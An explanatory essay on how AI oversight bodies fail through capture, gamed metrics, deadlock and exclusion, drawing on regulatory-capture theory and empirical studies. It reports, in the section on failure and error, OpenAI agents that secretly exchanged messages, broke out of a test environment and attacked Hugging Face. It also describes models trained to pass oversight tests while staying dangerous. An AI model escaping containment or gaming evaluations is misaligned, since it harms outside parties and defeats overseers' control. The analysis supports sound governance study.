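# How AI oversight bodies fail: capture, gamed measures, deadlock and exclusion

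## What AI oversight bodies do and four ways they fail

AI oversight bodies are groups with a mandate to review an AI developer's or user's decisions and to advise on, delay or block them. They range from committees inside companies to regulators and gatherings of governments. Much of their work concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general AI capability at the time. A typical question is whether a company may release a model that is very good at finding software flaws when criminals might use it.

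AI oversight bodies repeatedly fail in four ways. Capture happens when a body produces an outcome against the public interest because those it oversees, or another narrow interest, influenced it. Gaming happens when a company improves a proxy metric without a matching improvement in what the metric stands for. A proxy metric is a measurable quantity used in place of something nobody can observe directly, usually a test score in place of safety. Deadlock happens when a body fails to decide because no proposal satisfies its decision rule. Exclusion happens when affected or dissenting people are absent from the body, or are present but have no effect on its agenda, decisions or record.

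### Who can advise and who can block

Company safety committees are closest to the decision, and their powers differ even within one company. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a stand-in decides whether the model is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, has more power. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

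Outside evaluators and auditors inspect and report. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, said that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's safety work from inside. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes the terms of its assessment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff may study a handful of OpenAI's models and some of the company's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. They may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends, sees the report before publication and can request redactions. Transluce keeps editorial control, takes no payment and will publish which of its requests OpenAI declined, but it cannot stop a release.

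SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. They add dates to a September accord that Duball saw as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

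Some government bodies only test AI systems, while others regulate them. The British government set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute in November 2023. The institute tests frontier models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities, but it relies on goodwill because it has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Part of this may change, because in October 2026 ministers tabled a clause that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026).

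From 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office can block a model by having it restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to guidance from the European Commission, of which the office is part. It can also request information and access to a model, require measures against risk, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The office prefers to start with informal talks about compliance. If a company offers commitments in a formal dialogue about a serious risk, the Commission can make them legally binding, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, and withdrawal or recall is the extreme case.

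International forums have the least power over companies. One of them, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, coordinates the work of the British institute and its counterparts abroad. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes all lacked regulatory powers, and joining a network does not give them any. A treaty could bind governments, but agreeing on one has proved hard in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The British MPs are now gathering evidence on a possible global convention on AI safety in 2027.

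In practice, the line between advising and blocking is blurred. Transluce, an adviser, will give its unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can act on them. Conversely, a committee may have the right to halt a release but never be in a position to use it. Economists and lawyers distinguish formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions.

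### What an oversight body needs

An AI oversight body needs information about the system it reviews, independence from those with a stake in its decisions, the authority to put those decisions into effect, and a decision rule that avoids deadlock.

Most of the information comes from the company itself. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations inside OpenAI seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Access to employees matters because they know which questions an outsider has failed to ask. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI,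 wrote to the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but if they are right, the committee now hears less than it did before.

A body that cannot inspect a company's systems must rely on the figures the company gives it, so the company can game oversight by improving only those figures. Full access would help but would not solve the problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from July 2026, notes that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate is weak evidence about a system that changes after it is issued.

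An oversight body that lacks independence is most likely to fail through capture. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) holds that auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, but notes that many of the people who understand frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. Auditors can also be compromised when the company they audit selects, pays or employs them, which *Outsider Oversight* says has happened in audits of companies' social and environmental records. The need for information also works against independence, because an institute with no legal right of access has reason to stay on good terms with the companies that let it in. Araujo and colleagues report the criticism that this closeness, though productive, might affect the institutes' impartiality.

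An oversight body needs authority for its findings to have consequences. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the work of outside evaluators may "not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee raised the case where a public body and a company reach different conclusions about safety. Under voluntary cooperation, nothing guarantees that anyone acts on the public body's view. Having objections that change nothing is a form of exclusion, and it can happen to a body whose members are well informed, honest and unanimous.

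A decision rule is the number or combination of members who must agree before a body can act. If the rule requires too much agreement, the body deadlocks and the default outcome (what happens when it reaches no decision) takes effect. If it requires too little, a majority can act without listening to anyone else, which is exclusion again. Outsiders often cannot tell which rule applies. For example, the memorandum with the California Attorney General contains no voting rule for OpenAI's committee. It refers to a September 2024 board resolution, which the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to publish.

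These needs and failures match only loosely. A company that controls what its overseers know can capture them as well as game their tests, and a board that excludes the people who bear the harm also loses their knowledge.

### Pressure

Pressure here means launch deadlines, money at stake, threats by staff or investors to leave, and political demands. Each tends to undermine one of the needs above.

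A deadline limits what reviewers can learn about a model. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that companies submit their models to a standards body up to thirty days before release. If reviewers needed more than thirty days to find something, they would have to find it after launch or persuade the company to wait.

Financial interests can weaken overseers' independence even when no one has acted improperly. The nonprofit whose committee can halt OpenAI's releases also owns 26% of the business, a stake that Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If the committee delayed an important model for a long time, the nonprofit's endowment could lose value.

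Employees who threaten to leave can undo a board's decision within days. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back after four days. The board had an undisputed legal right to dismiss him but could not make the decision last. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so the episode doesn't show whether a decision made on safety grounds would have held.

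Political pressure can favor caution or speed. The auditing deadlines of December 2026 came out of a meeting between the six companies and a White House task force, where the demand was for more checking. A government that fears falling behind a rival country may press for speed instead. In either case, members of an oversight body may start to consider which answer their government wants.

### A board of nine

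Suppose a nine-member board must decide whether a company may release a new frontier model. The company has announced a launch date and sent the board its test results. The board can approve the release, approve it with conditions, or refuse it.

The board is captured if members approve a release they should have refused in the public interest, because they hope to work with the company later or have come to see its staff as part of their own circle. It is gamed if the company trains the model on questions much like the board's until the model passes, but the model remains as dangerous in ordinary use as before. It is deadlocked if members are split between approval, conditional approval and refusal, and no option has the votes required under the rules. It is exclusionary if nobody who would bear the harm has a seat, or if the chair keeps a member's objection off the agenda and out of the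 minutes.

### Failure, error and bad luck

Suppose the board approves the release, and three months later criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. That harm alone does not show that the board failed.

The members may have asked sensible questions, read the evidence with care and still misjudged it. They may have had too few people to check the company's work. They may also have disagreed reasonably about risk. The first gap on the MPs' list is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm, and without a threshold, two careful reviewers can reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. Finally, they may have made a sound decision and been unlucky, since a board that accepts small risks for good reasons will, over enough releases, approve one that does damage.

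These cases differ from the four failures in how the board reached its decision. A captured board would have decided otherwise without the company's influence. When measures are gamed, the scores rise but the danger does not fall. The evidence for either failure is in records from before the harm that show what the members knew, what they asked for and did not get, who prepared the figures, who objected and how the objection was handled.

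One case shows how hard this can be from outside. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI's restructuring, compiled the public record. In May an OpenAI team had noticed that agents meant to be isolated were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later.

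Some of this looks like honest error, and the resumption after three days could reflect time pressure. It is unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee failed, because the public record does not show whether anyone told it about the earlier warnings. Lack of capacity is another possible explanation, since the committee's members are part-time and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff.

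A staff shortage is a means of capture if a company withholds staff so that its overseers see less, but it is closer to neglect if the overseers never asked for help. In OpenAI's case, the memorandum obliges the company to supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board has the last word in a dispute. The best evidence for distinguishing capture from neglect there would therefore be whether the committee asked for staff and what answer it got.

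Good outcomes are just as ambiguous. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). An oversight body may have forced that decision, or the company's managers may have reached it unprompted. The decision would be evidence that oversight works under pressure only if an oversight body forced it.

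## What counts as capture

Claims of capture usually start from the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for that industry's benefit.

Stigler treated regulation as a product. An industry with enough political strength can get the government to coerce people on its behalf. It could ask for cash, but new firms would then enter the industry to share the money, so a rule that keeps them out is worth more. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with such rules because each voter loses too little to study the matter, while each firm gains enough to pay for lobbying.

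Some of Stigler's evidence came from truck weight limits in the early 1930s. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Across the country, limits were looser in states with long rail hauls, where trucks were weak competitors. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, relay another explanation from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Thinly populated states tend to have longer rail hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so regulators who cared only about safety might have produced much the same pattern.

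Events also went against the strongest version of the theory. Within a few years the United States had begun to deregulate airlines and trucking and had adopted consumer and environmental rules that industry opposed. In 1976 another economist, Sam Peltzman, revised the theory. In his version, regulators balance the demands of industry and consumers to win the most political support.

Stigler wrote mostly about rules that were too strict on newcomers. Later writers extended the idea of capture to rules that are too weak or never get made. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review describes a broad sense of capture that includes special interests' effect on "state intervention in any of its forms" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). In the Tobin Project's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), editors Moss and Carpenter use "corrosive capture" to mean industry pressure that strips regulation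 away, which they think is now probably more common than pressure to expand it.

A weak rule can even make AI less safe than having no rule. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to study one company that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. If the law sets a badly formulated minimum for safety spending, the first company can leave the safety work to the second, and overall safety may fall.

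### An outcome and a cause

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A harmful rule that no company wanted is therefore not capture, and neither is industry support for a rule that serves the public. The harm may lie in what a rule requires, how officials enforce it, or how the government sets up the regulator.

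New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a stricter definition from Carpenter and Moss, under which regulation must move away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly" and through the industry's own intent and action. Both conditions fit AI oversight poorly. A board that reviews a handful of releases may face only one decision that really matters, and the harm may be done by the time a pattern appears. People who admire a company may also defer to it without anyone at the company planning that they should. It makes more sense to let a single decision count as capture, and to require that something caused the shift but not that anyone planned it.

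### Channels of influence

Wei and colleagues separate direct channels of influence, which run straight to policymakers, from indirect ones, which pass through academics, the media, private regulators or the public. Direct channels include lobbying officials, dragging out procedures, and shaping officials' incentives with donations, threats or the prospect of a job. The movement of staff between government and industry is known as the revolving door.

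Information capture works by controlling what overseers know or pay attention to. A company can set the agenda, withhold or select facts, or send more material than anyone can read. Suppose the company that wants approval from a nine-member board sends it 4,000 pages on whether the new model could help someone build a weapon, and nothing on what happens when criminals run thousands of copies at once. Even if every page is accurate, the board spends its month on the question the company chose.

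Cultural capture works through shared identity, relationships or status, without any bargain. A board member who trained with the company's chief scientist and values her good opinion may read an ambiguous test result the way she does. In a chapter of the Moss and Carpenter book, James Kwak used the idea to explain how financial regulators came to identify with the industry they supervised before the 2008 crisis.

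A company might influence the board indirectly by giving a grant to a university laboratory whose staff later advise it. One of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a company can support researchers who already agree with it, so that their views reach more people without the company having to change anyone's mind. This becomes capture only if those researchers then influence policy and the policy is worse as a result.

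Contact with industry is not improper in itself. Overseers need companies' expertise, and Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation desirable for that reason. A ban on all contact would protect a board from industry influence, but it would also cut the board off from that expertise.

### Is AI oversight especially prone to capture?

Metcalf (2025) argued in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that the field of AI safety has enormous potential for capture. Dickinson, who cites him, gives three reasons, which are not equally strong: rapid innovation, companies' superior knowledge, and the concentration of resources in a few companies.

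Rapid innovation makes officials depend on whoever is up to date, but it is a better reason to expect outdated rules than captured ones. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many legal thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would have missed them, although they were plainly at the frontier. Ball adds that a threshold set at today's frontier will later cover smaller firms too, as ordinary models catch up with it. Rules can fail in the first way, and burden smaller firms in the second, without any lobbying. Rapid change also makes lobbying for a favourable rule riskier, since a company can't be sure which rules will favour it in two years' time.

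The strongest part of the case is that companies know more than officials. Dickinson describes two gaps. Officials may lack technical skill, and even skilled officials may not know how people use a product or how its developer weighs one risk against another. A government can narrow the first gap by hiring, but the second requires access to the company. In the meantime, officials rely on companies for the skill and knowledge they lack. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* reports that companies such as Scale AI set, or helped to set, many of the safety validation standards at the British and American AI safety institutes. This dependence becomes capture only if it makes the standards worse. Outsiders can also discover some things themselves, as the vulnerabilities found by the British institute show.

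A company has far more at stake in a rule than any single voter, so it has more reason to spend money on influencing it. But companies also spend against one another. Chipmakers, model developers and the businesses that deploy the models often want different rules, much as farmers with trucks opposed the railways in Stigler's example. Most of the public supports AI regulation, with surveys finding between 62% and 79% in favor, according to Metcalf. Still, someone who supports regulation in general has little reason to read a draft law's definitions, where a company can gain a great deal.

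Dickinson presents California's 2018 privacy law as an illustration of capture. In this account, a wealthy property developer funded a ballot initiative for strong privacy rights. Legislators feared that voters would pass it, so they hurried through their own law, which included some language from lobbyists and industry insiders that softened its requirements. The law was better for the companies than the initiative would have been, but worse for them and better for the public than having no privacy law. Many disputes about capture are disagreements over which of these comparisons to make.

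### The principal, the supervisor and the firm

A company that knows more than its overseer can hide things from it, and has a financial reason to do so. In 1986 the French economist Jean Tirole built a model of how these two factors combine, and in 1991 he and Jean-Jacques Laffont applied it to regulation.

In the model, a principal, such as a legislature, wants to know something about a firm but lacks the time or skill to find out, so it employs a supervisor, such as a regulator. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* traces capture to this delegation, because the regulator's own incentives may pull it away from what society wants.

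First the principal sets the rules for the firm and the rewards for the supervisor. The supervisor then investigates and sometimes finds proof of a fact the firm wants to hide. The supervisor cannot forge proof, but it can pretend to have found none. Before the supervisor reports, the firm can offer it something in return for silence.

Let G be the firm's gain from concealment. The firm will spend up to G, but not all of that reaches the supervisor. A bribe is illegal, so the firm has to use a later job, a consulting contract or a favour, which usually costs the firm more than it is worth to the person who gets it. If k is the share that survives the cost of a covert transfer, the supervisor can receive at most kG. Let R be how much better off the supervisor is if it reports honestly than if it stays silent, leaving aside the firm's offer. Honest reporting is secure when

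R ≥ kG.

Suppose the proof would delay a release and cost the firm $1 billion, and that k is 0.001, so only 0.1% of what the firm spends reaches the supervisor. The firm could still get 0.001 × $1 billion, or $1 million, to the supervisor. Honest reporting must be worth at least that much to the supervisor in money, reputation, peace of mind or punishment avoided. If the stakes rise to $10 billion and the safeguards stay the same, the figure becomes $10 million.

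The principal can respond by raising R, either by rewarding disclosure or by creating a real chance that the supervisor will lose its job for staying silent. A higher salary does not raise R if the supervisor keeps it whether or not it reports. The principal can also lower k, for instance by banning supervisors from working for the firm afterwards. If that cut k to 0.0002, the most the supervisor could receive in the $1 billion case would fall to $200,000.

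Laffont and Tirole found that a principal worried about collusion would also lower G, by designing regulation so that firms have less to gain or lose from it, even if the rules become less efficient. An option to approve an AI model's release to a small group of users might do this. If an unwelcome finding led to a limited release that cost the firm $200 million, instead of a full delay that cost $1 billion, the most the firm could offer would again be $200,000.

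The number of people who hold the proof also matters. If only the chair of the nine-member board sees it, the firm can offer the chair the whole $1 million. If all nine members have it and any of them could publish it, the firm has to pay all nine to stay silent, and the same $1 million comes to an average of at most about $111,000 each.

In the basic model, the firm never pays a bribe if the principal sets the rewards correctly. The threat of capture still leaves the principal worse off, because it has to spend more on the supervisor's rewards and use blunter rules. An absence of bribes therefore doesn't show that the risk was small.

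### Capture without a bargain

The value of k here is invented, and an estimate for a real AI oversight body would be hard to defend. A bigger limitation is that the model leaves out capture without a bargain. Its supervisor finds the proof, understands it and then decides whether to accept payment for staying silent. Under information capture, the supervisor may never see the proof, and under cultural capture, it may see the proof and sincerely judge it harmless. The firm pays nothing in either case. Raising R to $10 million would not help, because the supervisor already believes it is reporting honestly.

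Carrigan and Coglianese mention a related criticism, that economic models include only a narrow range of selfish motives for officials, although many enter public service because they believe in an agency's mission. Belief in a mission can protect an official against bribes. But an official who thinks the mission is to help the country's AI companies win a race may favor those companies without being offered anything.

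The model also leaves out time. A supervisor and a firm that deal with each other for years can build trust and exchange favours without agreeing on a price. Finally, the basic model assumes that the principal wants to know the truth, but a government facing an election may not want to know it.

### A company wants a rule that helps the public

In December 2018 Microsoft called for a facial recognition law that would require documentation, independent testing, human review of consequential decisions and guarantees against unlawful discrimination. When Washington State considered a bill, Microsoft was also trying to rule out a ban. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted a halt to the technology until its makers met strict conditions. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (2021) treats Microsoft's campaign as an apparent case of regulatory capture.

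Under the two-part definition, a law that Microsoft sought out of self-interest and succeeded in getting would be capture only if it fell short of what the public interest required. A law with testing and human review would meet that test if the public interest required a ban, even though it was better than having no law. If it served people better than a ban, it was a good law that a company also wanted. Carrigan and Coglianese criticise Stigler for assuming, without showing, that the interests of industry and the public conflict.

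### Incumbents back costly licensing

Stigler's original account of capture covers established companies that ask for expensive licences. Suppose a licence to train large models costs $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $40 million. The large company might gladly pay the fee to keep the start-up out of the market.

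But a heavier burden on small firms doesn't prove capture. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's later view that health and safety rules can do more good than harm and still limit competition. Small drug companies find it harder than large ones to bear the cost of proving that a medicine works, and many small banks closed or were sold under the Dodd-Frank reforms that followed the financial crisis.

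The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. The name comes from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers profited from. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, whose sincere campaign can also benefit large companies. The theory may explain how a licensing law passes, but a law can be worth having even if some of its supporters stand to profit from it.

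Whether the licence is a case of capture depends on what the $20 million pays for. If it pays for tests that would catch dangerous models, and the start-up could build such a model, the large company's advantage is a side effect. If a $1 million test would catch the same models, the other $19 million protects only the large company. The licence is then a case of capture, provided that lobbying added the extra cost. The advantage may also be smaller than it looks. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that regulatory barriers matter much when a single training run costs a billion dollars, a sum that keeps out most rivals anyway.

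### A government bends its own safety agency

Suppose a minister tells a safety agency to hold back a warning until after an election, or to fail a model because the head of the company has criticised the government. This should count as capture, because the governing party's narrow interest in keeping power has displaced the public's interest. Wei and colleagues' definition doesn't cover it, because no company has influenced the agency. But Stigler wrote that the state may single out an industry for "alien purposes", and Carrigan and Coglianese cite later work on politicians who use regulation to extract benefits for themselves. Tirole's remedy doesn't help here, because the principal who sets the supervisor's rewards is the one who wants silence.

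Capture can be hard to tell apart from legitimate policy change, because voters elect governments to change policy. In 2025 the United States gave its AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a narrower role. According to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), the centre turned towards standards and innovation, and its evaluations now concentrate on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. Some would call this an elected government setting priorities, while others would say the government made a safety body ignore risks that were inconvenient for industrial policy.

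The change was public, so opponents could argue against it and voters could punish those responsible. That makes it a weak example of capture without further evidence, such as a suppressed finding or a company's influence on the decision. A public change can still be capture, since a government can openly fill a board with loyalists. But a secret instruction to alter a test result would be much easier to classify as capture.

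### Whose public interest?

Judging whether an outcome goes against the public interest requires some idea of what that interest is, and people disagree about it. Wei and colleagues found 14 different goals for AI regulation in 17 interviews. Dickinson fears that new laws aimed at AI will entrench the largest companies, and would rather have courts apply existing law. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policy for Whom?*, also want to free AI policy from capture, but through an openly anti-capitalist programme of redistribution and democratic control over technology. If a government followed Dickinson's advice, Ericson and colleagues might well say that industry had captured it.

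Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests defining the public interest by the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Capture then means that special interests have moved policy away from the law's goals. This definition at least gives both sides the same text to argue about. It is less useful where there is little law to compare policy against, as with CAISI, which Mehta says has no mandate to demand reports of AI incidents or to enforce anything. It also misses capture of the legislature itself, which is one reason a rule may never exist. For a committee inside a company, the nearest equivalent to a statute is the committee's written mandate, which the company may have drafted.

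People can often identify capture without agreeing on ultimate goals. For example, people who disagree about innovation and equality can still agree that a board shouldn't end up approving a model because someone hid the test results from it. Costly licensing is harder to judge. Two people may accept the same facts about a licence and reach opposite verdicts because one cares more about competition and the other about a small gain in safety. They should argue about that trade-off directly, because calling the licence "capture" obscures it.

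Companies also use accusations of capture as a lobbying tool. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies whose accusations suit their own interests, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among their examples. An investor in start-ups stands to gain if legislators see a licensing bill as favouring the start-ups' larger rivals. The accusation may still be true, and a competitor has good reason to notice an unfair rule early.

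According to the New Rambler Review, Carpenter and Moss complain that most people who allege capture don't rigorously try to establish a cause. An accuser should be able to say what the body would have decided without the influence, and how the influence reached it. A stricter early draft of a rule and a company memo that prompted the change would be good evidence of influence, though the accuser would still have to show that the stricter draft was better. A company's satisfaction with the final rule is much weaker evidence, because companies sometimes have reason to welcome good rules.

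## Evidence of industry and political influence on AI regulators

Researchers have recorded hundreds of examples of AI companies trying to influence their regulators. There is much less evidence of capture, in which such efforts lead to worse decisions.

### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American policy experts in government, universities and think tanks. They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

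| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies tell legislators that regulation would lose an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university laboratories and so shape what they study |
| Information management | 9 | A company withholds details of its training data |
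| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives' technical or social standing |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence the press that policymakers read |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Companies slow down the work of a standards body |
| Information overload | 1 | Companies send officials more comments than they can assess |

Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy to affect competition, which was Stigler's main concern. Most did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about its influence. There was also little to capture, because the United States was not yet enforcing any rules written for such systems.

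The counts show which channels experts noticed, and some are easier to notice than others. For example, companies set the agenda partly in public, but a company that withholds a test result may leave no trace. The list may also have prompted some answers. The companies' side is missing because the researchers contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

Public registers suggest that industry had more access than other groups. Wei and colleagues cite a count by Cheng and Tanglis, who found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them. That year, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry. Registers do not show what companies asked for, however, and according to Wei and colleagues, many companies that support regulation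 in public are much less supportive in private.

### Counting influence in the news

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hype about what AI can do, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common arguments accompanying them were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that it is red tape (15%).

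The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection that colleagues had shared in a private forum, and they chose that collection because it was about capture. They took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the Reuters articles, and revolving-door moves appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The lobbying figures depend so heavily on who picked the articles that they are little help in estimating how common lobbying is.

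The researchers also counted conduct that many people would not call capture. One of the largest categories, "elusion of law", includes companies that ignore or misread copyright, privacy, labour and competition law. Breaking copyright law does not in itself influence a regulator. It would fit the definition of capture only if officials then failed to enforce the law because the company pressured them.

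Trained readers often disagreed about which mechanisms they saw in an article. Two team members labelled each article separately, and on the first pass they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on, so both readers accepted all 249 final labels. Another team using the same list could reach a quite different total.

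These counts are good evidence that companies use many tactics and often pair them with the same few arguments. Investigators can also use the counts as a checklist. The counts can't show that influence changed an outcome, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

Suppose a company meets officials twenty times while they draft a rule, and the final rule leaves out a testing requirement that was in the first draft. The evidence of lobbying would be the same whether the officials dropped the requirement because of the meetings, because no laboratory could run the test, or because they had decided to drop it before the first meeting. More articles about the meetings would not show whether they caused the change, but a comparison with a similar agency that the company had not lobbied might.

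### Who brings evidence to regulators

Researchers can get closer to a regulator's decision by examining what people send it. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They removed short comments, duplicates and mass mailings from an initial 13,698, which left 2,664, and then used a language model to find the sources each comment cited.

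Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than other commenters did, which suggests they were not overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

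Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms speak from experience while their associations make the legal arguments. A regulator could therefore hear a well-documented industry case even if individual companies cite few sources.

The study also tested whether industry mainly cites itself. More than half of the 779 commenters cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them produced about 55% of all self-citations. Of those 38, thirteen were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. If repeated self-citation narrows what regulators read, a few organisations of several kinds are mostly responsible.

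Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That is a fair reading, but citations cannot show what a company chose to leave out. A company might cite little because it has little evidence, keeps its evidence to itself, or has already made its case in a meeting. The study also did not measure whether comments affected regulators, since many of the proposals had not yet led to a rule.

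Research on other fields has found mixed evidence of industry influence on rules. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment, especially one from a well-resourced group, to show a court that they considered it before rejecting it.

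### A causal study of patent examiners

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), by the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, provides an example of stronger evidence from outside AI. They studied the US patent office, where some examiners later take jobs with firms whose applications they handled. They could compare an examiner's decisions about a future employer with decisions about other firms.

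Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of the leniency extended to firms that were only prospective employers, which suggests that examiners were trying to improve their job prospects. This pattern is harder to explain if firms were simply hiring examiners who already shared their view of what deserves a patent. The leniency also appears to have lowered patent quality, since the resulting patents attracted fewer citations. The researchers called their results suggestive of capture.

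The method requires thousands of similar decisions to compare, which AI regulators don't yet have. The evidence on the revolving door in AI consists of single cases, and the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much it mattered. Two of them independently brought up Cédric O, a former French minister who became involved with the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. His contacts may well have helped him get a hearing. But the French government also had its own reason to protect a promising French company, so we can't tell from this case how much his contacts affected the negotiations.

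The study makes it reasonable to suspect that officials who join AI companies were lenient beforehand, but it does not show that they were. The suspicion is strong enough to justify keeping records that would let someone check, such as which official handled which company and where that official went next.

### New York's RAISE Act

There are few decisions to compare, so the best available method is to follow a rule from draft to final text and ask why it changed. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became weaker between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators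 agreed to remove that ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers must still publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them.

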